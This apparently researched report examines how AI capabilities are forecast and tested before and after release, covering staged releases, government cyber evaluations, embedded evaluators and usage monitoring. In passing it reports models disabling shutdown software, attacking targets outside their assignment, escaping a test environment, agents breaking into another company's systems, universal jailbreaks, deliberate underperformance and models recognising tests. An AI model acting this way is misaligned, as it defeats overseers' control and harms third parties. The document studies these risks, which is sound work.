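Forecasts of social effects have more often been too high. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously overtake them. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and increased its number of radiologists by 55%. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. One hospital can grow for many reasons, but this example shows that employment in a profession can rise even when AI is heavily used there.

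Company managers made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, the share reporting a reduction was about half that, yet 39% now expect one in the coming year.

Some people have made both kinds of error at once. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay about what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. They also say that AI has not manipulated elections, though many people expected it to, and that few foresaw how many people would turn to AI companions or suffer delusions linked to flattering chatbots. Better capability tests might have improved the technical predictions,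 which were already good.

The pattern has exceptions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Revenue depends on adoption, so forecasters can underestimate how much people use AI, as well as what it can do.

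The published record is also weighted towards questions with quick answers. A benchmark forecast can be checked within a year, while many predictions about jobs or education stay open for decades. A prediction that looks too high today may be wrong only about timing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. One question covered AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so nobody can score the answers until 2046.

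## Testing before release and limiting early access

Forecasters and legislators need to know what a model can do while they can still act on the information, so the best time to test it is before the public gets access. A developer can give a new model to a few users first, or let outsiders test it before launch. Researchers can also try to predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

### GPT-2's nine months

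In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months.

| Release | Parameters |
|---|---:|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
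| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the process, describes what the company and its partners studied in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI also trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but thought this rate was too low to rely on the detector alone.

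OpenAI looked for misuse throughout the staged release of GPT-2 and found no strong evidence of any. The staging probably did little to prevent misuse, because no widespread misuse is known to have followed the full release either. GPT-2's text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, so propagandists had little to gain from it.

The restriction didn't last the full nine months. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original about ten weeks later. Still, the staged release allowed time for surveys and experiments that nobody could have finished in a few days.

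### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the company considers it too powerful for general release. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme that Anthropic announced with the model.

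The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

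Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress. AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that its performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff defending it, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. It got stuck on the ordinary computer network there, so the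 test didn't show what it could do with the industrial equipment.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The increase on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. In an attack as long as The Last Ones, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the completion rate. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each one right about 96% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and about 98% of the time to finish 60%.

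The public had no access to Mythos Preview when these results came out, so its evaluation lag is negative. But the April result was out of date within about a month, even though Anthropic hadn't announced a new model. A test done before release measures one version, and the public may eventually get a better one.

### What the delay gave defenders

Restricting a model delays wider access to its abilities only until another developer offers similar ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public before the end of April, and it also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from using that ability, but the period when only Anthropic's chosen partners had a model this good lasted less than a month. Open-weight models are estimated to lag by four to eight months, so a comparable model that anyone could run without safeguards would follow between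 August and December.

Not all defenders could use the time equally well. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview in April, while CISA, which helps protect American civilian infrastructure, reportedly had no access. It also describes a leak involving Mythos as a sign that Anthropic's security wasn't good enough for such dangerous abilities.

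The best measure of the benefit would be the number of serious security holes that defenders found with Mythos Preview and repaired before attackers had a model as good. A repair protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, which can take much longer than a month. Organisations without access could still use the warning by following AISI's advice to install security updates regularly, control who can log in, and keep full records of network activity.

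Restricting access can also serve a company's interests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the publicity around Mythos "fear-based marketing". He runs a competitor, but outsiders without access could not check Anthropic's claims, which is a good reason for an institute like AISI to publish its own results.

OpenAI restricted an ability instead of a whole model when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the first of its models to reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale for hacking ability. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full ability. This let the public use Astra for other work, but it made the safeguards much more important, because if someone defeats them, every customer may be able to hack with the model.

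AISI had also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The Next Web reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model, unprompted, attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs. AISI didn't publish the result until 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

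### How long outside testers get

The British and American institutes need developers' consent to test unreleased models. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 kept this testing voluntary in the United States and ruled out compulsory licences or approval. The order told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but didn't publish it.

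The American centre, CAISSI, has also become less open. AP's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that members of Congress began asking in August why it had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. Its unpublished tests can still help agencies and developers, but not the public. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

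Outside testers had limited access from the start. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023. A passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version and fine-tuning it, and the testers had done neither. The post describes METR's later pre-release work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots.

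Testers also have less time than they once did. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months for GPT-4, while some had less than a week for o3. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That is a fair answer for tests that a program can run and score, but automation doesn't give experts more time to devise new tests.

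Outside testers still had little time before releases in 2026. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra but got four, and tested less than it would have otherwise. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, at least 20 business days are often necessary. METR's usual evaluation takes at least one to two weeks even when all the tasks already exist, so four days would rarely be enough for it.

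### GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards

AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability and the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from using it. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. Transformer reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that OpenAI's outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. AISI couldn't test the final version properly, so it couldn't confirm that the fix worked.

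Finding a jailbreak wasn't unusual, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. But the time needed to find one varies widely. For some kinds of request, the effort AISI's experts needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Six hours is therefore a useful measurement of the version AISI tested, but there is no such measurement for the repaired version.

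Transformer objects that the public had to take OpenAI's word that the repairs to GPT-5.5 worked. It doesn't claim that the model was dangerous, and it acknowledges that the repairs may have worked and that OpenAI can also monitor requests and ban suspicious accounts. A second AISI test might have shown within a few days whether the repairs worked, but a fix made shortly before launch leaves no time for one unless the developer is willing to delay the release.

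Testing safeguards properly also takes longer than sending a model a list of forbidden requests. In a paper of 13 November 2026 described by Business Standard, Anthropic argues that a model may refuse a request at first but comply after several follow-up questions. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative. Testers have to simulate whole conversations to find such failures. Refusal tests can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything can score well while being useless.

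### Evaluators inside the companies

Testers get more time if they can work inside the company while a model is still in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research points out that the problem arose long before the final version, which is what outsiders usually test. Some risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone.

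On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. Anthropic acted first, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture also helps other companies adopt Anthropic's products, so it has a commercial interest in the company whose safety it is meant to judge.

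METR has the strongest access so far. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work at the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table lists the main terms at both companies.

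| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
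| METR, at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards success at tasks | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

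This account of OpenAI's terms relies mostly on documents quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantial conversation. Three recently fired OpenAI safety employees accused the company of retreating from the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

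Four months is still much longer than the four days SecureBio got for Astra. The right to explain what is missing also has some value, because it lets readers distinguish a reassuring result from a test that never covered the question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to describe the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

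The first published result from inside Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers make faster progress. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement where a second opinion would be most useful.

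Embedded evaluators have not yet shortened the evaluation lag much for abilities that reach the public. OpenAI's first assessments cover how models behave in training and inside the company, and whether the company's safeguards would detect bad behaviour. An evaluator who watches a model develop might still notice a new ability months before the model's release, but the agreements would have to give the evaluator time to investigate it and permission to publish by launch day.

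### Predicting abilities from smaller models

If developers could predict a model's abilities before training it, testers could build suitable tests while the training ran. OpenAI tried to make such predictions for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also made good predictions for most of a set of 164 programming problems, though it left out the 15 hardest. Extrapolation failed on another test, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 got almost every question right.

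*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) used the results of smaller models to predict those of models trained with ten times as much computing. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score across a set of difficult tasks, and by an average of 18 points for single tasks. If a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it succeeds at half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the forecast is 40%, an error of 18 points means the true figure could be 22% or 58%. The company couldn't tell from the forecast whether the model needs the stronger safeguards.

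Fine-tuning can reveal an ability in models that are otherwise too small to show it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned small models on a task with varying amounts of data. With more data, smaller models could do better than chance. Snell and colleagues extrapolated this trend to estimate how large a model would have to be to do better than chance without fine-tuning. They could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, so this gives roughly a year's warning.

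Forecasts based on past trends can also be fairly accurate for known tests. Early in 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The best published score at the start of 2026 was about 81%. An error of about 6 points is small, especially since at least 16% of the benchmark's problems turned out to be faulty.

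None of these methods could have told OpenAI to try JavaScript on GPT-3, because each needs a task that somebody has already written down.

### How large a safety margin needs to be

A developer can also allow for uncertainty by adding safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. The margin has to cover growth in the model before the next test, as well as improvements that users add later. In terms of training compute, a simple estimate is:

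**margin = growth before the next test × gain from later enhancements**

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* planned a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better methods. It also planned a buffer of about sixfold, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for later enhancements if effective compute has grown fourfold by the next test. But most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave gains equivalent to more than five times the training compute. To cover both the fourfold growth and one such technique, the buffer would have to be at least twentyfold. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

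With a margin of 20, the company would have to add safeguards about two years before the plain model became dangerous, because training compute takes about that long to grow twentyfold if it grows four- to fivefold a year. Testing after every doubling instead of every fourfold increase would cut the margin to 10. Better elicitation during the test would cut it further, because the margin would no longer have to cover techniques the testers had already used.

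The same reasoning works for test scores. The UK institute found that outside scaffolds raised success rates on software problems by almost 40% in late 2024. A developer that wants to stay below 70% success should therefore act when its own test without outside scaffolds gives 50%, since a 40% improvement would raise 50% to 70%. But the institute's figure came from one benchmark at one time. A developer would need a separate estimate for biology or hacking, and the next enhancement may work better than any so far.

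### What the law requires by release day

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including its results, by the time they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

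The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it promise to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and tests by the time they put the model on the European market, with a short extension in some cases. The AI Office doesn't have to publish these reports, so a company can meet the deadline while the public still has no test results. The code is based on duties in the AI Act that are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

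These rules can eliminate the evaluation lag for the risks they cover. They mainly concern disasters such as attacks with biological weapons, and wouldn't have required OpenAI to measure how well o3 could identify where photographs were taken or how ChatGPT affected learning. NPR reports that no law yet requires outside testing, so a developer can meet a reporting deadline with its own tests.

### Abilities nobody thinks to test

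The main objection to testing before release is that testers can't test for abilities they haven't imagined. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, accept that dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly and remain unnoticed. They still want assessments before release because a developer may not be able to control a model once it has spread. They recommend repeating the assessment and updating the safeguards whenever important new information emerges about a released model's abilities.

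Restricted release helps with this problem only if the selected users are numerous and varied. If one prompt in 100,000 would reveal an ability, as in the earlier example, a thousand users writing ten prompts each would have about a 10% chance of finding it. With 100,000 such users, the chance would be over 99.99%. Security experts with access to Mythos Preview are likely to ask it about security, so they may learn a great deal about its hacking abilities and nothing about its medical ones. A developer could include teachers, doctors and lawyers in the early group at little extra risk, since it can ban a user or withdraw the model.

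### Models that recognise a test

Testers increasingly worry that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are now so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how they act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that evidence from tests is still useful. He sees fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

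This objection is weaker for capabilities than for behaviour. A model can behave well in a test and badly afterwards, but it can't fake an ability it lacks, and it can hide one only by failing deliberately. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of failure in models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password. Because these models were trained to underperform, the experiment doesn't prove that fine-tuning would work on a model that resisted for its own reasons. Embedded evaluators can also study records of ordinary work inside the company, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

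### Who decides, and who has to wait

Developers still decide whether to release a model, regardless of the test results. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would change this for some models. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access before release, and the agency would have 30 days to examine dangerous abilities, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations.

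Thirty days is much longer than outside testers usually get, but setting a legal deadline doesn't give the government the staff to meet it. The bill lets a company release its model if the government doesn't finish in time. A shortage of experts at the agency would therefore not delay a release, but the public might assume the agency had checked a model when it hadn't. Gottheimer also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Even so, they could help by running tests that require no secret information.

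Every restriction also keeps useful abilities from people who would use them well. A small hospital can't use a restricted model to find security holes in its own software, and university researchers can't verify the developer's claims about the model. GPT-2's critics made the same complaint in 2019. Restricting only the dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra, avoids most of the harm to ordinary users, but it doesn't help security researchers whose work looks like an attack. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI addressed this with a "Trusted Access" programme that lets vetted users make requests that look like attacks. The programme works best for people with an employer or university to vouch for them.

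## Testing and monitoring after release

For many models, outsiders can start testing only once the public has access. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine models had a result published by launch day. The companies may have tested more models privately.

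### How long American tests of Chinese models took

The American testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), has examined several Chinese open-weight models after their release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first report, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, 2025) and, in spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and its joint report with the British institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), are both dated July 2026.

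| Model | Public access | Report | Days | What the report covered |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 | Same report |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 | Same report |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | 8 capability benchmarks, censorship |
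| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | At most 30 | 9 capability benchmarks, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 (date on the cover) | 22, but probably 31 or more | 9 capability benchmarks, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 online; weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | 7, or −4 from the weights | Hacking only |

These waits are for an independent government test. The evaluation lag can be shorter because developers usually publish some scores of their own. For example, Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2, but none for hacking, security or safeguards.

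GLM-5.2 has two figures because the report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17". The public version therefore can't have appeared before 17 July, 31 days after the model's release.

The 253 days between R1's release and its evaluation are a poor measure of how fast the centre can work, because the White House did not tell it to publish evaluations of Chinese models until July 2025, six months after R1 came out. The delay still mattered, because downloads of DeepSeek models had grown about elevenfold since January by the time the report appeared. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking took 36 days to appear, but few people were using that model. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point.

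The wait for the newest model in each report fell from 40 days to 7 in under a year, but the table is weak evidence of a steady decline. The wait for DeepSeek V4 Pro may have been only a few days, depending on when in April it came out, and the wait for GLM-5.2 was probably longer. The report with the shortest known wait was also the narrowest.

The centre then stopped publishing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the administration blocked its model reports in June 2026. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for the centre to resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two July reports still came out. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, asked the Commerce Department why the centre no longer published results on censorship and propaganda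 in Chinese models. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. By then, a Chinese model released in mid-August would have gone 12 weeks without an American report.

The centre may still be testing models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that NIST had identified the newest model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) as the open-weight model most capable of hacking. Kimi K3 had beaten Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July, so the committee was probably referring to a later test of a newer model.

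The centre still helps to build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI has run about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. The partnership began in February 2025, and its first benchmark came about 20 months later.

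Chinese organisations published tests of newer models that autumn. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 came out on 17 October 2026, and about ten days later the press reported test results from the Beijing group Fangcun AI. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests that warned of an imminent shutdown, but in 2% when testers told it to allow the shutdown. These tests mostly measure behaviour rather than capability, and the model often seemed to recognise them as tests.

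Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 26 November. If "0813" means the model was released on 13 August, following the naming pattern of R1-0528, the assessment came out 105 days after the model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI says the company agreed the fee in advance and could not change the findings.

### Kimi K3 in seven days

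UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the average is the better measure. Kimi K3's average is close to the 16 steps that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, averaged in AISI's spring tests.

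The other test was ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known faults in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, but the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

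The institutes' assessment was quick but limited. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their hacking tests, and they called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' scores combine several benchmarks. The report does not cover biology, censorship or general software work.

The tests may also have underestimated the model's capabilities. The institutes gave it at most 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, and AISI had earlier found that models often keep improving as the token budget grows. Users could later fine-tune the weights or build better scaffolds, which the tests did not cover. Refusals probably didn't lower the score, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

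Khanna's letter cites reports that the model escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. The House Homeland Security Committee says an American AI company reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee doesn't name the company, which may have an interest in how people see Chinese competitors. If the claim is right, any reassurance the July result gave about Chinese models in general was out of date about two months later.

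A quick test can still be useful. The quick test of Moonshot's model produced its result four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, when the company could still have withheld them. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Three days would be enough to run ready-made tests that a program can score. Publishing those results first and a fuller report a month later would make sense, as long as the first report makes clear which abilities it left out.

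### Watching how people use a model

A company that hosts a model can also look for unexpected abilities in its users' conversations. Having employees read them would invade people's privacy, so companies use models for most of the reading. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
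2. A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar conversations get similar numbers, and groups them into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster and sorts the clusters into broader categories.
4. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On real data, it exposed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless by itself, so a filter that judged them one at a time would have missed the network.

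Anthropic's Economic Index uses the same method to match conversations to a list of occupational tasks. Its first report, in February 2025, covered about four million conversations, more than a third of which concerned computing and mathematical work. The September 2025 edition reported that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Capability tests could not have shown this change, because they don't measure what people choose to delegate.

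OpenAI and the economist David Deming published a larger study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in the same month. Models classified about 1.1 million conversations, and no researcher read the messages. About 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. The share of messages about images and other media jumped in April 2025, soon after OpenAI added a better image generator. A company that checks such figures every week could see people take up a new ability almost at once, but outsiders had to wait until September to see this jump.

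Monitoring systems record what people ask for, but the records often don't show whether the answers were good. If thousands of people ask a chatbot to diagnose a rash, the company learns that it needs to test the chatbot's diagnoses, but someone still has to run the test. Usage data are most useful for choosing what to test next.

Rare uses are hard to find this way. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 reveals an important ability. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten examples, probably too few to form a cluster, and the privacy rule would require discarding a cluster that small anyway. The company could search for the ability directly, but only if someone already suspected it existed. Such analyses also omit data from business customers whose contracts exclude it.

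The method doesn't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because the developer never receives the conversations. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, but that much of the use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product. The committee had to request documents and briefings from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to learn how firms use these models, and its investigation took seven months.

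Researchers without direct usage data can use two rough substitutes. One is the number of downloads, but a single download may serve a million customers or none. The other is traffic on services that offer many models, such as OpenRouter. Fangcun AI reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there in the week after its release, more than any other model. That figure shows rapid uptake but not what people used the model for, and it excludes use elsewhere.

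### Letting models search for abilities

Models can also do some of the searching. Lu, Hu and Clune proposed a method called Automated Capability Discovery in February 2025. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", and the two can be copies of the same model. The search repeats these steps:

1. The scientist sees some earlier tasks and their results, and proposes a new task with instructions and a way to score it.
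2. A program checks that the task runs, and the scientist repairs faults.
3. The program finds the most similar earlier tasks, and a model decides whether the new one is different enough to keep.
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and a program or another model scores the attempts.
5. The task and the result go into an archive, from which the scientist gets its next examples.

When the search ends, a program groups the archived tasks into broader abilities and weaknesses, and a model writes a report. Lu and colleagues tried this on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The search produced thousands of tasks in dozens of areas, and people who checked the automatic scores largely agreed with them.

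Even with high agreement, most flagged results can be wrong when surprising abilities are rare. Suppose the scientist invents 5,000 tasks, 1% of them reveal a surprising ability, and the automatic score is right 95% of the time. The search would flag about 48 of the 50 real surprises and about 248 false ones, so about five out of six flagged results would be wrong. An expert would have to check about 300 tasks by hand, which is still far fewer than 5,000.

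Other tools write tests for something a person has already named. In the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues that included an early sycophancy test, models wrote 154 sets of test questions, and human raters agreed with 90% to 100% of the answer labels. Anthropic released a newer tool, Bloom, in December 2025. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom invents situations that might provoke it, plays them out with the model under test and scores the result. Scores from its best judge model had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores. In nine cases out of ten, Bloom distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately given odd behaviours. Anthropic says that producing four sets of tests with Bloom, covering 16 models, took a few days.

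A harder check is to hide something in a model and see whether a search finds it. In July 2025, Anthropic tried this with a model it had trained to pursue a secret goal. An automated investigator identified the goal in 13% of its attempts, and combining findings from many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. That experiment and Bloom both concern behaviour, not ability. A hidden ability might be easier to find, because the model can try the task, or harder, because there are so many tasks to try.

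The scientist can also propose only tasks that it can generate and score. It might well have proposed asking GPT-3 for JavaScript, but it is less likely to propose a problem that only a nurse or a customs officer would recognise. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's November 2026 update, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Automated search therefore looks most promising for abilities that a program can check easily, and developers could run it just as well before a release as after it.

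### Keeping research current

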